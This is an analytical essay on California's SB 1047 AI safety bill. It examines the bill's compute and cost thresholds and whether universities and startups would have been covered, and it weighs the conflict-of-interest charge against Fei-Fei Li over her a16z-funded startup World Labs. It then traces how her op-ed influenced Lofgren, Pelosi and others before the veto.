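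In May, the bill still applied to models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities", according to Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). Over time, the capability test would have covered models trained with much less computing, because developers usually learn to match older models more efficiently. Wiener acknowledged "good faith concerns" about the burden on academics and smaller developers, and said he was considering changes to the definition. By July, the bill had dropped the capability test and added the $100 million condition.

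That cost included only the computing used to train the model, not salaries or data. The computing was valued at average cloud prices when training began, regardless of discounts, so a university with free access to a public supercomputer would have had to value its computing time at the market rate.

A developer could also come under the bill by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, which had its own thresholds.

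| Threshold | July text | Final text | Who could change it from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for original training | More than 10^26 operations | Same | A state agency |
| Cost of original training | More than $100 million | Same | Only the legislature, apart from inflation |
| Compute for fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Same | A state agency |
| Cost of fine-tuning | No minimum | More than $10 million | Only the legislature, apart from inflation |

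The agency was the new Frontier Model Division in the July text and the existing Government Operations Agency in the final text. a16z complained that the July text put "no requirements or guardrails" on the division's power to change the definition. This was an exaggeration, because the division had to aim for the models that posed the greatest risk and consider federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community.

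But a16z had found a real gap in the rule on fine-tuning. With no minimum cost, the division could have lowered the compute threshold far enough to cover a small company or a university laboratory. Falling chip prices would have had the same effect more slowly. The $10 million minimum closed this gap in August. The Carnegie Endowment cited it as a response to the open-source community's concerns. The final text also required a nine-member board to approve any new threshold. Two members had to be academics with expertise in AI, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

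### What 10^26 operations cost

Published figures make it possible to convert the compute threshold into dollars. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, the largest prominent open-weight model when Li wrote, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 41 percent of its theoretical speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by a Chinese developer, assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a chip closely related to the H100.

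At Meta's speed, one chip does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

The result depends on the hourly price. At $3 an hour the same run would cost $208 million, and at $1.44 it would cost about $100 million. Below $1.44, a developer could have used more than 10^26 operations without being covered by the bill. At $2, the compute condition was harder to meet than the cost condition, because $100 million bought only 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

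Llama 3.1 405B met neither condition. Its 3.8 × 10^25 training operations would have taken about 26 million chip-hours and cost about $53 million. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million, so the text did not yet affect anyone fine-tuning on a small budget.

### How far universities were from the threshold

Li herself had supplied some of the best evidence on whether universities would have been covered. In November 2023, according to Stanford News (2023), she told an audience that she knew of no university with more than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. She concluded that "not a single university can train a ChatGPT model".

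Individual laboratories had far fewer GPUs. Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all its work, ITPro Today reported, and Stanford as a whole had 300, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) noted that Princeton announced it was buying 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced it was buying 350,000. The startup xAI was using 100,000 to train its latest model.

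Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for their paper *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical project could use one to eight GPUs for days or, at best, weeks, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The team recruited this small sample through social media and word of mouth, and asked about single projects, not whole universities. One respondent expected a public program to give Swiss universities 10,000 H100 GPUs to share.

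The table below shows how long different numbers of H100 chips would take to reach 10^26 operations if they all worked on a single model without a break, as efficiently as Meta's did.

| Resource | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of a typical academic project | 8 | 990 years |
| A laboratory slightly smaller than Stanford's language group | 64 | 124 years |
| Princeton's purchase | 300 | 26 years |
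| The most Li thought any university had in 2023 | 1,000 | 8 years |
| The Swiss public program | 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 6 months |
| xAI's cluster | 100,000 | 29 days |

Most university clusters had slower chips and weaker connections between them than Meta's, so the real times would have been longer.

### Could public money have changed this?

Li expected universities to cross the threshold only if public investment in AI grew. Crossing it was physically possible, since the Swiss program's chips could have performed 10^26 operations in less than a year.

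The program's actual results were more modest. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes training figures for Apertus-70B, an open model from Swiss public institutions. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens with 4,096 chips, using about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token. This rule gives the figure that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B. Apertus is the flagship model of a country with one of the most generous public programs in the world, and the rule puts its training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of SB 1047's threshold.

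Public programs also have to share their chips among many users. The 69 million chip-hours in a single covered run would give 1,000 research groups eight chips each for a year. Stanford HAI wanted something closer to this from the National AI Research Resource, the federal program that Li promoted.

A private university that trained a model covered by the bill would have had the same duties as a company. If it studied the model without releasing it, the final text would have exempted it from the assessment and safeguards required before wider use, because these did not apply to use only for training or "reasonable evaluation". The remaining duties would have been unfamiliar to a research laboratory, but a university able to commit $139 million of computing to one model could probably have managed them. Li also gave no reason to think that a model that could help someone make a biological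 weapon would be safer because a university had trained it.

### Public universities and the definition of "person"

Li wrote that the bill would harm the public sector as well as academia. But only a "person" could be a developer, and both versions of the bill defined a person as an individual, a company, an association or "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. A state agency does not fit this definition, and a public university such as Berkeley probably does not either. Stanford and Princeton do, because they are private.

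Lawyers could have argued that the bill covered work at public universities, but neither of the two likely arguments seems strong. One is that California's constitution entrusts the University of California to a corporation, the Regents, and corporations are on the list. This ignores the word "nongovernmental". The other is that a professor, who is an individual, trained the model instead of the university. This would make employees personally responsible for their employer's project. National laboratories would have been a harder case, because private contractors run several of them.

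If the definition worked as it appears to, the bill would not have covered much of the investment Li wanted. Public universities and government agencies could have trained models of any size without counting as developers. Her prediction that academia would "fall under SB-1047's regulation" was plausible only for private universities such as her own, and only if they received far more computing power than any university had.

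### CalCompute

The bill also proposed to give universities more computing power through a public cluster, CalCompute. Wiener had promised in his May letter that public and private money would fund low-cost access to it for startups and academic researchers.

Under the July text, California's Department of Technology would have hired consultants, including representatives of universities and national laboratories, to create the cluster. The consultants would have had to plan for a fully state-owned cloud platform, staff to run it and train its users, and a way to choose which projects to support.

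The California Legislature reorganized the plan in August. Under the final text, a 14-member consortium, with members from universities, labor organizations, public-interest groups and technical fields, would have designed CalCompute. It would have had to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California, which could have accepted private donations for it. But the consortium would only have written a framework, including a cost estimate and possible funding sources, by the start of 2026.

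Neither version of the bill specified a budget or a number of chips for CalCompute. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million. Li did not mention CalCompute. She could reasonably have thought an unfunded plan was too little to make up for the harm she expected from the bill, though she could also have asked the legislature to fund it.

### Startups with $100 million to spend

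Wiener argued in his May letter that the bill would not cover the "vast majority" of startups because they did not train such large models from scratch. Marcus told Li that companies able to afford $100 million training runs were presumably worth billions and were "not exactly 'little-tech.'" An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2024), published two days after Li's op-ed, described the bill as applying to "the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems".

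a16z had already answered this argument. It wrote on 2 August that many AI startups, including several in which it had invested, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. It claimed that even early-stage companies "routinely" had training costs above the threshold.

This confuses a company's total funding with the cost of one model. If a startup had raised $150 million and trained ten models, none of them would have come close to the threshold. To reach it at 2024 prices, the startup would have needed to spend $139 million on computing for a single model, on top of paying staff and buying data. A startup that could do this probably had several hundred million dollars.

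Some startups could have been covered. xAI was a young startup, but renting its 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $1.75 billion a year. The bill would have treated such a company like Google, because coverage depended on the model, regardless of the developer's age, revenue or number of employees. So supporters who told startups that they had nothing to worry about were generalizing, though the exceptions were very well funded.

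a16z also pointed out that large companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups have to pay outside counsel. This is a fair point about the few startups that would have crossed the line. A safety protocol may cost about as much to write at a company with 50 employees as at one with 50,000, and the smaller company has less revenue to cover it.

When a startup adapted another company's model, as many do, the duties would have stayed with the original developer unless the startup's own fine-tuning passed the separate threshold. The firm was wrong to write that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

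The July text included a small benefit for companies that rent computing power. Operators of large clusters, and developers selling access to covered models, would have had to publish uniform prices and could not have discriminated unlawfully between customers. Cluster operators could still have offered free or discounted access to academic institutions. Wiener presented the price rules as a way to promote competition, but they were not in the final text.

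### Was the threshold arbitrary?

Y Combinator had called the threshold arbitrary in June, before Li did, according to GZERO Media, and a16z used the same word in August. Wiener's figure of 10^26 operations matched the threshold already set in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required testing and reporting for powerful models, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The dollar figure was meant to exclude small companies.

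The bill copied its threshold of 10^26 operations from an executive order, which does not justify the number. Like a speed limit, the threshold does not mark a point where the danger suddenly changes. Speed limits are useful because faster cars are generally more dangerous, and the threshold could be justified in the same way only if models trained with more compute were generally more dangerous.

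DeepSeek-V3 showed in December 2024 how weak that link could be. DeepSeek reported that, in its tests, the model was the strongest open base model available. Training took only 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. By the six-operation rule, that was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newsom had made a related criticism of size thresholds when he vetoed the bill.

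This is a good reason to doubt that size is a reliable measure of risk, but it weakens Li's argument about universities. If researchers can build strong models with much less computing, they have less reason to cross the bill's threshold. In about 13 months, Princeton's 300 chips could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used. The problem would then have been that the bill missed capable models, whereas Li complained that it would cover too many.

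a16z made a different objection, that the thresholds would soon be out of date. It expected the number of models the law covered to at least triple within a year, and predicted that Moore's Law, the long-run tendency of chips to improve, would soon bring in many startups. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" that were less powerful than a modern smartphone.

The comparison would hold if the bill had counted only operations. Because the bill also required more than $100 million of computing, better chips would have taken some models out of its coverage. If the price of computing had fallen by 28 percent from the $2 example, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered, and a company would have had to train a larger one to come under the bill. More models would have been covered only because developers chose to spend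 more on them.

### The numbers in 2026

They did choose to spend more, but the companies with the most advanced closed models rarely publish how much computing they use, so it is impossible to list exactly which models were above 10^26 operations in 2026 or what they cost. The companies with the most chips are the most likely to have developed such models. Meta's 350,000 H100s could have reached the threshold in about eight days, and both Meta and xAI could have passed it before buying any newer hardware.

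a16z's own figure for growth gives a sense of the scale. If training compute had kept growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, ten times the threshold. At the speed and price in the 2024 example, that run would cost about $1.5 billion. Actual costs would depend on newer chips, but this is a long way from the budget of a small company.

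Many open-weight models stayed well below the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives enough detail to estimate training compute for several, including DeepSeek-V3, Step-3, MiniMax-Text-01, Falcon-H1 and Apertus-70B. Under the six-operation rule, each used roughly 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The guide dates from February 2026 and does not give full figures for every model, so some open-weight models may have passed 10^26. But a developer could still publish a competitive model without approaching the bill's limits.

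### Depending on other people's models

Universities and small companies were more exposed to the bill as users of models than as developers. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, between 70 and 80 percent of academics used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning models, running them and training small ones. Only 17 percent trained models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch.

If the bill had led large companies to withhold their models' weights, some of these researchers would have lost more than others. In the usual 16-bit format, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes of memory, while eight of the best chips in the survey had 640 gigabytes in total. Many laboratories therefore could not have run that model without compressing it, and 41 percent of respondents had no way to spread one job across several machines. For their daily work, the researchers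 relied on models far below the threshold, which the bill gave nobody a reason to withhold.

Better-equipped universities had more to lose, particularly in safety research that requires the weights of the most capable models. Startups that rented enough computing to build on the largest open models also had more to lose, because the developers of those models were the most likely to cross the bill's threshold.

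## World Labs and the conflict-of-interest charge

When Li warned that SB 1047 would hurt "little tech", she was running a startup herself, World Labs. One of its lead investors was a16z, the venture firm that had campaigned against the bill since June. Her critics said that she should have told her readers about the investment, that it had shaped her opinion, and that she was repeating the firm's arguments. They often treated these charges as one, but the evidence for the first is much stronger than for the other two.

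### The company and its investors

World Labs develops "world models", AI systems that learn from video and other visual data how objects look and move in three-dimensional space. It hoped to sell them for design, games and visual effects, and later for robots. Li co-founded the company with three other researchers and became its chief executive.

Li's relationship with a16z predated World Labs. Casado and Wang (2024), two investors at the firm, wrote in *What's In a World?* that they had known Li for nearly two decades and that she had advised the firm on AI "many times". She approached them about world models in 2023.

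On 6 May 2024, the Fortune newsletter *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game* (Goldman, 2024) relayed a Reuters report that Li was building a startup with money from a16z and Radical Ventures. The company's name and the amount it had raised were still secret. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) cited a Financial Times report of 17 July that the company, World Labs, had raised about $100 million in two rounds, the second at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Li had launched it in April while on partial leave from Stanford, where she still co-directed HAI.

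World Labs did not publicly announce its work until September, five weeks after the op-ed. Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up* reported that the company had raised $230 million from investors led by a16z, New Enterprise Associates and Radical, but World Labs would not give a valuation. The phrase "billion-dollar startup", which the critics used, therefore rested on anonymous sources.

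The critics might have used a detail from Casado and Wang's post of 13 September, which described Martin Casado as having taken up "part-time residence" in World Labs' offices to help the company turn research into a product. Brice called Casado "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists opposing SB 1047, which was awaiting Newsom's decision when the post appeared. The post does not give the date Casado moved in, so he may not yet have been there when Li wrote her op-ed.

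World Labs has grown much larger since 2024. In February 2026, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. The software company Autodesk supplied $200 million of it, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). The announcement does not name a16z, though its list of investors is incomplete. Whether or not a16z invested, the relationship continued. World Labs (2026) lists on its website a July 2026 conversation in which Casado interviewed Li about her company's purchase of another startup.

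AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). It announced on 16 November that the purchase was complete (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026). If a16z still held its stake in November, it received AMD shares for it. The price was about eight times the valuation newspapers reported in 2024. Li's financial interest in her company therefore turned out to be large, but this does not help establish what she was thinking when she wrote about SB 1047.

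### What Fortune's readers were told

Fortune's biographical note on 6 August described Li as "a computer scientist who is widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI.'" Neither the note nor the op-ed mentioned World Labs or a16z. Both also omitted Stanford and HAI, so the note looks more like a careless biography than an attempt to present her as purely an academic. By 2026 Fortune had not added a disclosure or correction.

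The magazine's own reporters knew about the investment, since Goldman had written about it three months earlier. But in July, Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, called Li simply a "Stanford professor". The same article did report that Dan Hendrycks, a prominent supporter of the bill, advised Elon Musk's company xAI and that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded his nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. On 26 August, Fortune (2024) described Li as a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher.

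Fortune did later connect the two subjects. Its report on the veto mentioned the $230 million in the same sentence as her opposition to the bill. Fortune's profile of her, published later that year, named both a16z and the op-ed, and said she was on temporary leave from her professorship but still oversaw HAI.

Other organizations that cited Li in 2024 used her academic titles. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted her op-ed the day after it appeared and introduced her as a professor and co-director of HAI (CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*). The Carnegie Endowment treated her as a voice of civil society and the public sector, a description that fits a Stanford institute much better than a venture-backed company. Eight members of Congress and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also relied on her. In Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats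 Democracy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that none of their statements mentioned her startup. Astral Codex Ten reprinted the passage.

The criticism began on the day of the op-ed, with online posts by the journalist Shakeel Hashim and by Jonas Vollmer. On 15 August, Lovely (2024) wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation, that a16z had recently backed Li's company and that this context had not appeared in Fortune. Hashim and Lovely (2024) wrote in *Lies and deception* that she had "failed to disclose" the investment. Lovely repeated the charge in The Guardian.

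To prove this charge, a critic has to show that Li had an interest, that it was relevant to her argument, and that the article concealed or omitted it. Public documents establish all three. The interest was relevant even without a16z, because Li led a small technology company and named "little tech" as one of the bill's chief victims. A reader might have found her case just as convincing after learning this, but needed to know it to take it into account.

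Li's best excuse is that World Labs was still working in secret, and a founder may not want to announce her company in an article about something else. But by August two major news organizations had named a16z as an investor. She could also have written that she ran a venture-funded AI startup, without naming it or describing its product.

It is less clear how to divide the blame between Li and Fortune. Editors normally write or approve an author's note, and the public doesn't know whether Fortune's editors asked Li about her financial interests or what she told them. Hashim and Lovely's phrase "failed to disclose" places all the blame on Li. Lovely's wording in The Nation was more careful because it left open who had omitted the information.

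Neither of those articles reports a reply from Li, Fortune or Stanford, or indicates whether the journalists asked for one. Hashim and Lovely did ask a16z and Casado, who did not respond.

### Did the investment shape her opinion?

Li's undisclosed interest is not evidence that it influenced her views. To show that, a critic would need something like messages between her and a16z about the bill, a draft the firm supplied or edited, or a change in her position after it invested. The critics produced none of these. Their case rests on her having a motive and on her closeness to the firm.

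SB 1047 would probably not have applied to World Labs in 2024, which weakens the alleged motive. The company had reportedly raised about $100 million by July, and it would have had to spend more than that on a single training run to pass the bill's cost threshold. Even after the September announcement, a run that just reached the bill's compute threshold would have cost an estimated $139 million, about 60 percent of everything the company had raised. It also had to pay a team of highly sought-after researchers.

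That calculation does not remove the motive. World Labs might have expected to cross the threshold later, and the $1 billion it raised in 2026 would have paid for several such runs at 2024 prices. A startup may also benefit from open models that other companies publish, and Li expected the bill to make those models scarcer. The founder of a young company also has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a lead investor, whether or not a bill affects her products. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had much more at stake than World Labs did.

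Li's tie to Radical Ventures received less attention. She had joined the firm as a scientific partner in 2023, and it had invested in Cohere, which develops large language models. Cohere was more likely than World Labs to train a covered model. Neither Lovely's article in The Nation nor the one he wrote with Hashim mentions Radical. It is not public whether the position gave Li a financial stake in Cohere, but a full disclosure would have included the position.

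The best evidence in her favor is that she held the views behind the op-ed before she had the company. She had campaigned for academic computing power since 2019. In a May 2024 newsletter, Goldman pointed out that Li was entering "the profit-seeking startup space" just as she was telling the Washington Post that industry concentrated on profit while public-sector AI aimed at "creating public goods". It would be odd for a founder to say this if her investors' interests were guiding her public statements.

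This record explains Li's concern about universities and public investment in the op-ed, but it explains much less about her views on developers' liability or her claim that the bill would "devastate" open source. Her earlier advocacy concerned what the government should pay for. How the law should treat developers of the largest models was a newer question, and by the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, she was already in contact with a16z about her company. There is no earlier statement from her about a similar bill to compare with the op-ed.

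Goldman's July article listed Li among the bill's opponents three weeks before her op-ed, but it neither quotes her nor gives a source for her position. Fortune has not marked the article as updated. Li's short statement in Context Fund's compilation suggests that the listing was right. If it was, she did not take her position from a16z's letter of 2 August, though she may still have formed it after the firm invested. Reuters had reported the investment in May, and a16z had published an open letter against the bill in late June.

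Other academics reached similar conclusions, including dozens who signed the University of California letter. As far as is known, most of them were not running startups funded by a16z. This makes it easier to believe that Li could have opposed the bill even without a financial interest, but it doesn't show what motivated her. Lovely, however, read the letter as a sign that an "unsupported claim" about the shutdown rule had spread through the universities.

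Marcus's belief in Li's good faith is also limited evidence. His letter did not mention World Labs. He has known Li for a long time, which makes him a useful witness to her character but not to her dealings with investors.

### Did she repeat a16z's arguments?

Lovely wrote in The Nation that Li was "parroting" a16z's talking points, and used the word again in The Guardian. Hashim and Lovely described a wider pattern in which the firm's misleading claims were "laundered" through more reputable people until others cited them as fact. Michaël Trazzi, who made a 30-minute documentary about SB 1047, likewise said the arguments passed from a16z to Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi.

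The firm wrote to Wiener on 2 August, four days before Li's op-ed. Its letter runs to 14 pages and cites statutes and court cases in footnotes, whereas Li's op-ed is a short article for general readers.

| Subject | Li's op-ed | a16z's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Arbitrary; would cover universities if public funding grew | Arbitrary; would soon cover many startups |
| Liability | Developers cannot predict every use of a model | Penalties and court orders go well beyond existing law |
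| Shutdown rule | People will not build on programs that might disappear | Applies to models outside the developer's control and helps hackers |
| Open models | Essential to universities and a source of innovation | Good for transparency and competition; the bill favors closed models |
| California | The bill would chill AI there and affect the whole country | Developers would leave for other states or countries |
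| University research | The bill would be a "death knell" | Not discussed |
| Bias and deepfakes | The bill ignores them | Only a remark that open models reduce bias |
| Public investment in AI | Her main alternative | Not discussed |
| Perjury and vague wording | Not discussed | Two of its seven main objections |
| Existing criminal law | Not discussed | Already prohibits the worst harms |
| US Constitution | Not discussed | The bill burdens interstate commerce and reaches outside California |
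| China | Not discussed | Chinese companies are catching up with American ones |

The two documents have five subjects in common, but their reasoning usually differs. On thresholds, a16z worried about startups and Li about universities. On liability, Li mainly argued that nobody can foresee every misuse, an argument that does not appear in the letter. a16z had said something similar on its website, but so had Y Combinator and Ng.

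Li's argument most resembled a16z's on the shutdown rule. Both assumed that the rule reached beyond the developer's own machines, the claim that Hashim and Lovely singled out. But a16z conceded in its letter that the rule covered modified copies only if a developer controlled them, while Li feared for the programs that people "download and build on". If she had worked closely from the letter, she would have had reason to avoid that mistake. She might have picked up the idea from a16z's earlier, looser statements, or from the open-source developers who had been complaining about the rule since before June.

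Her wording is closer to the open letter that a16z published in June. In the passage Goldman quoted, the firm warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect". Li wrote that it would "stifle our open-source community", "chill California's AI ecosystem" and have "troubling downstream implications". The resemblance is suggestive, but these are all stock words in arguments against regulation, and two people could easily choose them independently.

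The phrase "little tech" is better evidence of borrowing. The letter of 2 August doesn't use it, referring instead to startups and small businesses. But Lovely wrote that a16z's most consistent theme was its claim to champion "little tech", and a June headline about Y Combinator's letter had used the same label. The phrase came from the venture capitalists' campaign and has no particular connection with academic AI. Li put it in quotation marks, perhaps because she knew it was someone else's term. Lovely thought it was a strange slogan for a firm that had invested in OpenAI and whose co-founder sat on Meta's board.

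Half of Li's article has no counterpart in a16z's letter. She said the bill's most alarming fault was its failure to address bias and deepfakes, which would have been an awkward argument for a firm that wanted less regulation of AI. Her call for public investment did not benefit the firm's portfolio either. She also left out the objections that mattered most to a16z's lawyers, so if the firm did supply her with arguments, she did not use many of them.

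Li shared some arguments and at least one slogan with a16z, and she helped to spread a claim about open source that was wrong by the time it reached Congress. "Parroting" implies that she copied the firm. Proving that would take a draft, a briefing note or an error that only a16z had made, and too many other people had made the shutdown claim for it to count. Trazzi's sequence shows the order in which people spoke, not who copied whom. Li could also have influenced a16z, which by its own account had often taken advice on AI from her.

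### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar accusation against Hendrycks, an AI researcher who helped write the bill and whose organization co-sponsored it. They said he had a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, he responded by giving away equity worth about $20 million.

The blog, which supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from that side, treated this as proof that Hendrycks was incorruptible and called his accusers "trolls". Later in the same post, it quoted Lovely's accusation against Li without objecting. It should have judged both financial interests by the same standard.

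The two cases differed, however. Hendrycks gave up his shares at great cost to himself, which makes it harder to claim he supported the bill for money. He did not cut every tie, because he continued to advise xAI, which supported the bill. His decision also had no bearing on whether the bill was any good, since its thresholds and liability rules were the same before and after.

Hendrycks gave up an investment and kept his main job. Li was chief executive of a company that she had just persuaded investors to fund, and she could not reasonably have been expected to leave it to publish an opinion about a bill. The usual remedy in her position is disclosure, and a single sentence under the article would have been enough.

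## From the op-ed to the veto

Fortune reported in mid-July, three weeks before Li's op-ed, that the lobbying over SB 1047 had reached a "crescendo." Wiener compared the two sides, AI safety experts and venture capitalists, to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. Others had already raised most of Li's objections, so a politician who repeated one in August could have learned it from a16z, Y Combinator or an open-source developer. Her influence is easiest to establish where someone named her or used an argument or phrase distinctive to her.

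Similar wording is weak evidence here, as it was for a16z's letters. On the day the op-ed appeared, the venture capital trade group NVCA (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that the bill would have "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation". Li warned of "significant unintended consequences" and wrote that the bill would "stifle innovation". Neither is likely to have copied the other that day.

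### Lofgren's letter of 7 August

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener the next day and, like Li, objected to holding developers liable for other people's misuse, to the kill switch, and to the bill's neglect of present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product around an AI system if its developer could "pull the plug at any time", and that the kill switch requirement would "decimate" the ecosystems around AI models. Li had given the same reason for opposing it and used the word "devastate".

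But Lofgren did not name Li in the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, and much of it made points that were not in the op-ed. Her first objection was that the science of AI safety was too young to supply the tests the bill required. She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. She also pointed to Meta's decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, neither of which Li mentioned, and she did not discuss universities or the compute threshold.

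A footnoted letter from a congressional office usually takes more than a day to prepare, so Lofgren probably reached most of her position independently of Li. She or her staff could have added the kill-switch passage after reading Li, but Y Combinator and a16z had been making similar complaints since June.

On 9 August, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, published an article that presented Li's op-ed and Lofgren's letter alongside its own opposition. A legislator who read it would have seen a leading scientist and a prominent Democrat agreeing with the lobby.

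### The amendments and the eight House members

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Lofgren led the group, which also included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued that methods for managing AI risks were still at an early stage and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products", which is essentially Li's first objection.

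Lovely had presented the eight members of Congress as relying on Li, but the passages Roll Call quoted contain her arguments and not her name. A San Francisco Chronicle report, republished by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, compared the members' arguments to those of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen. It mentioned separately that Li had criticized the bill in her op-ed and onstage at Stanford.

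Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, had also issued a statement. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he wanted regulation to address misinformation, deepfakes and a growing wealth gap, but feared that this bill would be ineffective. The Chronicle reported that he was also concerned it could punish developers and stifle innovation. Li had used almost the same words, though the Chronicle was paraphrasing Khanna.

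The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill that same day, with the amendments that eased its rules on liability, enforcement and fine-tuning.

Many of these changes came from Anthropic, which had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener removed or modified provisions outside what it called the "safety core", starting with broad enforcement before any harm had occurred. According to Government Technology, Wiener dropped the planned Frontier Model Division at Anthropic's suggestion and added the fine-tuning exemption in response to critics around Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator.

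Li had not asked for any particular amendment, so it is hard to credit her with one. The amendment closest to her complaints changed the shutdown rule, fixing a gap in the wording that Andreessen Horowitz had identified before her op-ed.

The amendments changed Anthropic's assessment. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had proposed. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill, but Newsom could no longer assume that every leading AI company except Musk's wanted a veto.

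The congressional critics Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the new public reporting rules in a letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, but still asked him not to pass the bill. They argued that people in California could download a dangerous model published in another state, so the government should instead control the physical materials needed to make weapons. They also feared that the few companies covered by the bill would gain influence over their regulators.

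Li had made neither argument. Lofgren and Eshoo credited their views to years of work on AI, including 15 committee hearings since 2019, and especially to advice from the committee's expert staff. The staff regularly consulted academics, open-source developers and venture capitalists, so both Li's opinion and a16z's could have reached them that way.

### Pelosi names Li

On 16 August, Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). She referred anyone interested in "a better path" to Li, whom she described as one of the world's top AI thinkers, and linked to the op-ed.

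Pelosi also linked to Lofgren's letter and the letter from the eight members, so she had other reasons to oppose the bill. Li added scientific authority from outside Congress, and Pelosi may also have taken an argument from her. According to VCPost's *California AI Bill Faces Backlash From US Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi* (2024), Pelosi wanted AI legislation that would help small entrepreneurs and academic institutions instead of favoring large technology companies. Li had named both groups together as victims of the bill, whereas Lofgren had defended small companies but not universities.

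Pelosi may also have had a personal motive. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) cites a Politico report that Wiener hoped to succeed her in the House and might have to run against her daughter Christine. Defeating Wiener's best-known bill could have helped the Pelosi family. The rivalry might explain why Pelosi joined a fight over state legislation, but there is no direct evidence that it did. It cannot explain why Lofgren had objected nine days earlier or why seven other members had joined her. Even if Pelosi wanted to damage Wiener, she needed a respectable public reason to oppose him, and Li had just given her one.

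Pelosi had appealed to Li's authority as a scientist. Gandhi, replying for Encode Justice to the members of Congress as a group, accused them of echoing the industry's talking points, whether they meant to or not. He urged them to listen first to scientists who had laid the field's foundations, naming Hinton and Bengio.

### OpenAI and the requests for a veto

On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that Congress, not the states, should regulate the most advanced models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, cited Lofgren and Pelosi but not Li, though one of his sentences probably came from her indirectly. He wrote that Pelosi and California members had warned of consequences that could "stifle innovation and harm the U.S. AI ecosystem". "Stifle innovation" was a standard phrase, as the NVCA letter shows. The rest closely matches the prediction in the headline of Li's op-ed that the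 bill would "harm the U.S. ecosystem", and Pelosi had just passed on Li's warning.

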